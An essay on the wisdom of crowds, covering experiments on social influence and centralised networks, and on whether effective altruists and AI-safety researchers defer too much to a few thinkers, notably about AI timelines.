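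In the centralised networks, accuracy did not reliably change on average, because the effect depended on the person in the centre. In 30 of the 57 usable group estimates, that person's first answer was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, and the error of the mean fell by 43 per cent on average. In the other 27, it rose by 19 per cent. The central person did not have to be accurate to help. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a central person who answers 120 is further from the truth than the group but still pulls the mean in the right direction. A group with such a centre therefore cannot count on becoming more accurate unless it has some way of choosing the right person.

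The students in Zurich had no central person, so their groups should have improved too. Becker's 2018 thesis, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, which includes a version of the same experiment, argues that the Zurich groups were too small for a statistical test to detect the improvement. Simulations based on the Zurich data support this. Lorenz and colleagues observed a small fall in collective error, so the two experiments conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In both, seeing other people's answers reduced diversity far more than it reduced the error of the average.

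### When the first guesses are skewed

If most guesses are moderate but a few are enormous, a group may benefit from having a central person whose guess has extra influence. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, model a centralised group's answer as a mixture of that person's guess and the plain average of everyone's. A few enormous guesses can pull the plain average far off. A randomly chosen central person is unlikely to have made one of them, so giving that person more influence usually brings the group's answer closer to the truth.

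Suppose the truth is 100, nine people guess 100 and the tenth guesses 2,000. The plain average is 290, which is 190 too high. Now suppose the group's answer is one third the central person's guess and two thirds the plain average. Nine times out of ten, the central person is one of the nine who guessed 100, so the answer is about 227 and the error falls to about 127. When the tenth person is in the centre, the answer is 860.

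The researchers tested the idea by reanalysing four experiments with a total of 2,885 people, 99 groups and 54 estimation tasks. The four included the ones in Zurich and on Becker's networks. For each task, they compared how well the first guesses fitted a symmetrical bell curve and a skewed distribution with a long upper tail. The skewed distribution was the better fit for most tasks, and the larger its advantage, the more likely a group was to improve after its members interacted. When the bell curve was the better fit, groups were more accurate if their members did not interact.

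This result accounts for some of the disagreement between earlier studies, but it is weaker evidence about centralisation. The reanalysis treats a group's first answers as decentralised and its answers after any interaction as centralised, on the grounds that some people are always more persuasive or more stubborn than others. It therefore counts even Becker's decentralised networks as centralised once their members have seen each other's answers. The data show directly that interaction helps more when the first guesses are skewed, but the claim that unequal influence is the reason comes from the model.

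Whether centralisation helps also depends on how success is measured. Almaatouq and colleagues measure how often the centralised answer is closer to the truth, and they note that other measures can give different results. In the example above, centralisation helps nine times out of ten, but the rare failure is so large that the expected squared error doubles. The group could also avoid the problem without a central person by taking the median of its first guesses, which is exactly 100. Using the median is a simpler way to correct the fault of the arithmetic mean that centralisation remedies.

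### What people see, and when

In the experiments on revision, everyone gave an answer before seeing any others. Many websites instead show visitors the current average rating before they give their own. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, tested a similar arrangement with nearly 2,000 people, 1,000 questions and more than 500,000 responses. The questions covered 50 subjects, from the ages of celebrities to the results of elections. The crowd's answer was the median for numerical questions and the most popular option for multiple-choice questions.

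Before giving their own answers, some participants saw the crowd's combined answer so far, some saw the three most recent answers, and some saw the three most confident ones. A control group saw no one else's answers. Showing the combined answer made the crowd's final answer less accurate than the control group's, while showing three individual answers made little difference. One possible reason is that three separate answers often reveal disagreement, which a combined answer hides. The combined answer can also pass early mistakes on to later participants, much as a cascade does.

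Exchanging reasons may work better than exchanging numbers. In the literature Becker reviews, Gustafson and colleagues (1973) found that group discussion produced more accurate estimates than answering independently, but written feedback did not. Navajas and colleagues (2018) found that small groups that discussed a question beat large crowds of people who answered alone. In the 1973 study, though, the groups answered several times and the independent participants only once, so part of the gain may have come from answering again.

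Discussion adds less when people have already heard the arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose alone between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. The participants then read a debate between two AI systems defending opposite answers, and chose again. Some of them went on to discuss the question in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator. In those groups, accuracy was 52 per cent before the debate, 63 per cent after it and 62 per cent after the discussion.

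The researchers also combined individual judgements into votes without any discussion. After the debate, the accuracy of majority voting rose from 43 to 62.5 per cent, and that of voting weighted by confidence rose from 46 to 65.3 per cent. These were the largest gains, but both methods started from lower accuracy. The final figures are too close to show that voting is better than talking, but they suggest that a group whose members have all read the same arguments loses little by voting straight away.

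### When agreement is evidence

People often see only a group's final answers and have to decide how much to trust its agreement. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, worked out when agreement is a good sign even if nothing else is known about the group's members. If each person's guesses scatter around the truth, widely for incompetent people and narrowly for competent ones, a group will usually agree closely only if most of its members are near the truth. In simulations with groups of 3 to 100, groups that agreed more closely tended to be more accurate, at every group size and for every mix of competence tested. Closer agreement was also a sign of competence, though a weaker one, since incompetent people sometimes guess well.

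The argument requires people to be independent and to have no shared bias.

Six experiments with 1,197 people in Britain tested whether observers take into account that people who agree may not be independent. In one, participants saw three experts' predictions of a share price and rated their accuracy on a seven-point scale. When the experts were independent, close agreement raised the rating by 1.88 points. When all three had invested in the share and would profit if others believed a particular price, it raised the rating by only 0.89 points. Participants gave less weight to agreement that a shared interest could explain, but they did not ignore it.

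Participants in another experiment did not discount agreement that followed discussion. They saw three similar estimates and were told either that the people had answered independently or that they had first talked at length. Average confidence was slightly higher for the estimates made after discussion (4.03 out of 7) than for the independent ones (3.78), the opposite of what the researchers expected.

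Pfänder and colleagues point out that this may be reasonable, because discussion often does make groups more accurate. The difficulty is judging by how much. In the decentralised networks of Becker and colleagues, the standard deviation of the answers to a typical question fell from 0.96 units to 0.55 after two rounds of exchange, while the error of the group's mean fell only from 0.70 to 0.62. An observer who used the standard deviation to estimate the mean's error would therefore have been cautious enough before the exchange but overconfident after it.

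## The charge that effective altruists and AI-safety researchers defer too much

Many effective altruists think the best way to do good is to prevent catastrophes such as human extinction. AI-safety researchers study how to stop advanced AI systems from causing harm, including harm on that scale. The two communities share funders, online forums and many members, who talk to one another constantly. An outsider who sees them agree is therefore like someone who sees a group's answers only after discussion, which may have brought the answers much closer together without making them much more accurate.

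Critics blame deference, which means shifting one's belief toward someone else's because of who holds it, without weighing their arguments. For example, a person might adopt a forecast because someone clever made it. The alternative is an independent impression, which is what a person would believe from the evidence and arguments, setting aside the fact that others believe it. The arguments can still come from other people, so someone who reads a forecast, checks the reasoning and finds it persuasive has formed an independent impression.

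### Why sensible deference can harm a group

The philosopher Mattias Skipper, in *Wise Groups and Humble Persons*, imagines a quiz in which two teams of 99 answer yes-or-no questions by majority vote. Each team has a captain who is right 80 per cent of the time and 98 other members who are each right 60 per cent of the time. The captain votes first, and the others see that vote before casting their own. On one team, the Humbleteers, the other members all sensibly trust the captain's judgement over their own and copy the captain's vote, while on the other team, the Intransigents, they all ignore it.

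Copying raises each Humbleteer's chance of being right from 60 to 80 per cent. But all 99 now vote the same way, so the team is also right only 80 per cent of the time. Each Intransigent is still right less often than each Humbleteer, yet the Intransigents' majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

A team can lose most of this advantage even if few of its members defer. If 20 of the 98 copy the captain and the rest vote independently, the team is right about 85 per cent of the time. If 49 copy, they and the captain form a majority, so the other 49 votes can't affect the result.

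Deference does better when the captain is much more accurate than the other members. If the captain is right 90 per cent of the time and the members 55 per cent, the group is right 90 per cent of the time when members copy the captain and about 86 per cent when they vote independently. The figures for independent voting also assume that members' errors are unrelated, which is unlikely if they have all read the same books. How much a real community loses by deferring therefore depends on how much more accurate its leading thinkers are than everyone else, and on how varied everyone else's mistakes would be.

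### Similar people, selected for agreement

*Doing EA Better* (2023), a long critique by about ten anonymous effective altruists, argues that the movement has too little variety to begin with. It describes the average member as a white man in his twenties or thirties from a well-off Western family, a utilitarian who studied philosophy, mathematics, computer science or economics at an elite university. The critics say that hiring and funding keep the movement this way by favouring "value-aligned" people. They say that in practice this means accepting a package of views, including utilitarianism and a particular approach to existential risk, rather than just wanting to do the most good, and that inexperienced people who accept the package are often chosen over experts who don't.

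The critics also say that the movement welcomes small corrections, such as rating a project 12 per cent higher, but resists criticism of its leaders or basic assumptions. They report that several senior figures, largely for fear of offending funders, tried to stop Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp from publishing a paper that criticised some of the movement's approaches to existential risk.

Selection can produce agreement even if nobody defers. Suppose 1,000 people hear an argument for working on AI risk and 300 find it convincing. If 80 per cent of those 300 and 10 per cent of the other 700 join the field, it has 310 members, 77 per cent of whom accept the argument. A newcomer who meets only these people will think the argument far more convincing than it is to people in general.

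The critique relies heavily on its writers' own experience. Its demographic details are probably the least important part, since socially mixed crowds are typically only slightly more accurate than homogeneous ones. Shared training and assumptions matter more, because they can push everyone's errors in the same direction.

One commenter on *We are incredibly homogenous*, an extract from the critique, replied that a community should have more than its share of intelligent and curious people, and that anyone who thinks utilitarianism is wrong should argue against it directly. Arguing directly is a good way to settle whether utilitarianism is true, but it doesn't help an outsider decide how much weight to give the fact that most effective altruists accept it.

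Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar case about AI safety. Much of the field's money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism. One of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. Researchers cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many work with, live with and date one another. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attributes the surge of work on mechanistic interpretability (the study of how neural networks work internally) to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

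Insularity has advantages. It is easier to vet a colleague than a stranger, and the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. People in a close-knit field also don't always agree. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which draws on interviews with experts in the field, found more opposition to standard views than the interviewer had expected, and more division on important questions than an outsider might infer, though many interviewees saw a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat. Selection would produce roughly this pattern, since people who join a field because they share a worry can still disagree about most other things.

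### The same ten people

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some very high level of ability. Many people in these communities quote one. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that only a small fraction of them had formed an independent impression. If so, people may be treating each other's views as separate evidence when they all come from perhaps ten people.

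In a comment on Joey's *Deference Culture in EA* (2022), Emrik gives an example of the value of separate evidence. Two people start with odds of 1:6 on some claim. One finds evidence that raises the odds to 2:1, and the other finds unrelated evidence that raises them to 1:2. Since the second person's evidence tripled the odds, the first person should triple theirs too, from 2:1 to 6:1, rather than settle on a figure between the two estimates.

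This only works if the evidence is separate. Suppose three friends read the same report, which triples the odds, and each mentions their new view to someone who still holds the original odds of 1 to 6. That person should move to 1 to 2, a probability of 33 per cent. Counting each friend as a new source would triple the odds three times, giving 27 to 6, or 82 per cent.

A commenter on Clarke's post recalls that in 2018 more than a dozen people told them AI was about to pass a certain threshold. When asked why, these people said that clever people they trusted were saying so, and the claim traced back to Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind. AI did pass the threshold about a year later. Believing Hassabis was reasonable, but anyone who counted the dozen people as a dozen independent forecasts would have been far too confident in the prediction.

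Clarke then tried to find out who people deferred to on AI timelines. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, the two communities' main discussion sites, named the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports that the most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had written an influential forecast. Each came up at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky followed, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone ranked below the four.

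Some of these people relied on similar assumptions or arguments, so Clarke also grouped them. Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano were in one cluster, centred on Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky was in another with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded. Kokotajlo was in a cluster by himself.

The survey partly supports the worry about ten people, since a handful of names dominated. But Clarke found more variety than expected, and more people who relied on themselves. Both findings come with caveats. Anyone could answer, so the respondents may not have been typical even of forum users. Some may have claimed a view of their own because the community admires people who have one. Others may have named someone outside the main clusters who in turn deferred to someone inside them. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much checking turns deference into an independent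 impression.

### When everyone reads the same report

The forecasts in that survey are now out of date. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded by greatly shortening the timelines of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo. They all now expect that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of them, had put the chance of this before 2029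 at 50 per cent.

The METR report was the biggest influence on the new forecasts. It also led Cotra (2026) to argue, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on the post. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists Christiano among those who made new predictions in response to the report. So three of the five people forum users named most often in 2022 were reasoning from the same document within two weeks.

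This is mostly not deference, since people who weigh the same strong evidence ought to move in the same direction. The forecasters also had other evidence, including Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it had automated. But their agreement supports the METR report less than the same number of independent forecasts would, because an error in the report would affect all of them. An acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR. Some deference was unavoidable, since even Cotra had not seen the unredacted report and had to take part of METR's judgement on trust.

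Not everyone reached the same conclusion, either. Mowshowitz thought shorter timelines were right but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent. He also complained that many people should have updated months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal progress. If he is right, some people had been waiting for a source they trusted, which is closer to the deference the critics object to.

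### How much deference is too much

Nobody can investigate every question that matters to them. Joey gives the example of John, who has read one book on effective altruism, has a settled career and wants his donations to do as much good as possible. John gives to charities recommended by GiveWell, whose staff compare charities full time, and Joey thinks he is right to defer. Sally has worked in the movement for years and has found some unusual opportunities, but she still gives her money to the movement's grantmakers because they have more experience. Joey thinks this wastes what she knows. On this view, people should defer less as they learn more, and less on questions of value, such as how to weigh extra income against lives saved, where even GiveWell is far less confident.

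Stefan Schubert, replying to Joey, argued that many effective altruists defer too little. He said that when judging the effects of an action, people should usually give other people's beliefs as much weight as their own, but most give their own far too much. He thought effective altruists had moved away from this habit, though probably not far enough. When another commenter asked for examples, he described some general patterns but said he could not demonstrate a case, because whether someone deferred too little depends on who was right about the question itself.

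Schubert and the critics can both be right. Schubert's argument is about what one person should believe before acting, and the Humbleteers make better individual judgements by copying their captain. The critics are concerned about how a group's combined judgement suffers when everyone defers in this way.

Kokotajlo doubted that effective altruists defer more than other people. Law students and graduate students defer too, he said, but effective altruists are more likely to admit it. He still thought effective altruists should defer less on average, and had found their deference on AI timelines particularly frustrating. Admitting to deference lets a listener trace a belief to its source, but it doesn't make the group's beliefs more varied.

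The same limitation affects a proposal in Tsvi's *The problem of graceful deference* (2025). Tsvi suggests that the people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe followed Yudkowsky into technical research and did too little to persuade the world not to build dangerously capable AI. He calls this a "distributed correlated failure" and includes himself in it. He now wishes that, when asked in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he had answered that it was mainly because Yudkowsky did. He thinks people could have kept deferring and still avoided the failure if they had said that they were deferring.

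Openness about deference would have shown how few judgements lay behind the strategy and made them easier to challenge. But if 50 people work on decision theory because Yudkowsky does, saying so doesn't make their research more varied. Tsvi's other suggestion, that people should have been more receptive to approaches they did not want to pursue themselves, addresses this lack of variety more directly.

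Wei Dai, who had criticised Yudkowsky's strategy at the time, objected that the over-deference was avoidable. Tsvi had called Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject. Dai replied that Yudkowsky had made obvious mistakes, such as thinking that a small team could win a race to build AI while also making it safe, and that anyone planning a career in the field could first have become expert enough to judge such questions. Tsvi answered that each of these questions could take a career to master, and that he had told dozens of newcomers to defer less. Both thought that people had deferred to Yudkowsky too much, but they disagreed about how much of this the difficulty of the subject excuses. Dai's point applies most strongly to full-time researchers, who are in Sally's position rather than John's.

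### Deferring to one's own group

The economist Philip Trammell used to think that effective altruists should defer to one another no more than to anyone else. He revises this view in *Ingroup Deference*. A member who has followed the community for years may know how it came to hold an unusual belief. The belief deserves extra weight if the community's members started with ordinary views and changed them after doing research, and less if they held it from the start.

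He illustrates this with a population in which half the people are sceptics, who initially give a claim a probability of one third, and half are enthusiasts, who give it one half. One of them does research that has a 10 per cent chance of justifying an increase of one sixth (about 17 percentage points), a 10 per cent chance of justifying an equal decrease, and an 80 per cent chance of showing nothing. She ends up at one half. She may be a sceptic who found something or an enthusiast who found nothing, and the second is eight times as likely, so a stranger should raise their own estimate by only a ninth of one sixth, or about 2 points. A friend who knows that she was a sceptic should raise theirs by the full sixth.

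By this test, Trammell gives the community's views slightly more weight than other people's on existential risk from AI, and much more on whether AI will cause explosive economic growth. He gives them less weight on polyamory, which he thinks is common among effective altruists because of their personalities rather than any study of it. He concedes that many members worried about AI before there was much research on it, and that people who found the worry implausible tended to leave.

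Trammell also rejects the common practice of dismissing sceptics because they haven't studied the arguments. Yudkowsky has thought about AI risk for decades and is worried, which is evidence that the risk is real. But Mark Zuckerberg knows that Yudkowsky is worried and remains unconvinced, which is evidence against it. Similarly, Sikh scholars know the arguments for Sikhism better than most people, but few outsiders conclude from this that they should convert.

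The test is hard to apply fairly. Mostly, only a community's members know how it formed its beliefs, and they have reasons to remember their research better than their predispositions. Starting assumptions may also deserve credit if they prove accurate. One commenter argued that effective altruists had always been unusually open to possibilities that sounded like science fiction, and that many of these had since come about. Trammell replied that outsiders can see this record too, so a member who gives it more weight than outsiders do needs another reason.

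### Stating impressions separately

The usual remedy is to keep two answers, an independent impression to share with the group and a final belief to act on. Skipper proposes a similar approach for the Humbleteers, who can keep trusting their captain but vote for the answer they favoured before seeing the captain's. In his example, this raises the team's accuracy from 80 to about 98 per cent without anyone having to become stubborn. Clarke suggests that people should say whom they are deferring to if they have no view of their own, and otherwise explain how they reached their view, for instance by spending half an hour putting their own numbers into someone else's model.

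This should reduce double counting and has little downside, but it is harder than it sounds. Commenters on Clarke's post warned that impressions and final beliefs become hard to separate over time, and that people who think they are responding to a technical argument may be using it as an excuse to trust the person who made it. They also hear only a selection of the arguments, since the person giving them may not know or mention the best replies.

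Even a sincere impression may not be independent of other people's. Skipper points out that if every member of a team consults the same outside adviser, their votes are no longer independent, even though the adviser doesn't vote. The METR report has a similar effect on estimates of AI timelines. Everyone who studies it carefully can honestly report an independent impression, but those impressions will all share the report's mistakes.

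Ignoring advisers altogether would be worse. In another of Skipper's examples, 100 voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time produce a correct majority about 82 per cent of the time. If each pair of voters instead follows its own adviser, who is right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right more than 99 per cent of the time, even though there are now only 50 independent judgements. Skipper concludes that people should leave an opinion out of their vote only when the loss of independence from including it would outweigh the gain in accuracy, but nobody knows how large either would be for AI timelines.

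### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured whether deference has made either community less accurate. Clarke's survey recorded whom people deferred to but not whether they were right. The rest of the evidence consists of arguments, personal experience and individual cases.

The evidence for this charge is mixed. Critics cite FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's largest donors until the exchange collapsed in 2022. *Doing EA Better* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's remark that hardly anyone associated with FTX's charitable fund foresaw the danger to the fund itself. A pseudonymous essayist had warned the movement about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires, but the essay won nothing in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. But Trammell thinks the movement was arguably ahead of most people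 on Covid and AI progress.

Neither kind of case isolates the effect of deference. A community can be wrong because its members copied a mistaken leader or because they separately made the same mistake, and it can be right because they copied a good leader. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to record members' forecasts on many questions before and after they learned what the leading figures thought, then wait for the answers. Forecasts of AI timelines would not be enough, because they all concern a single question.
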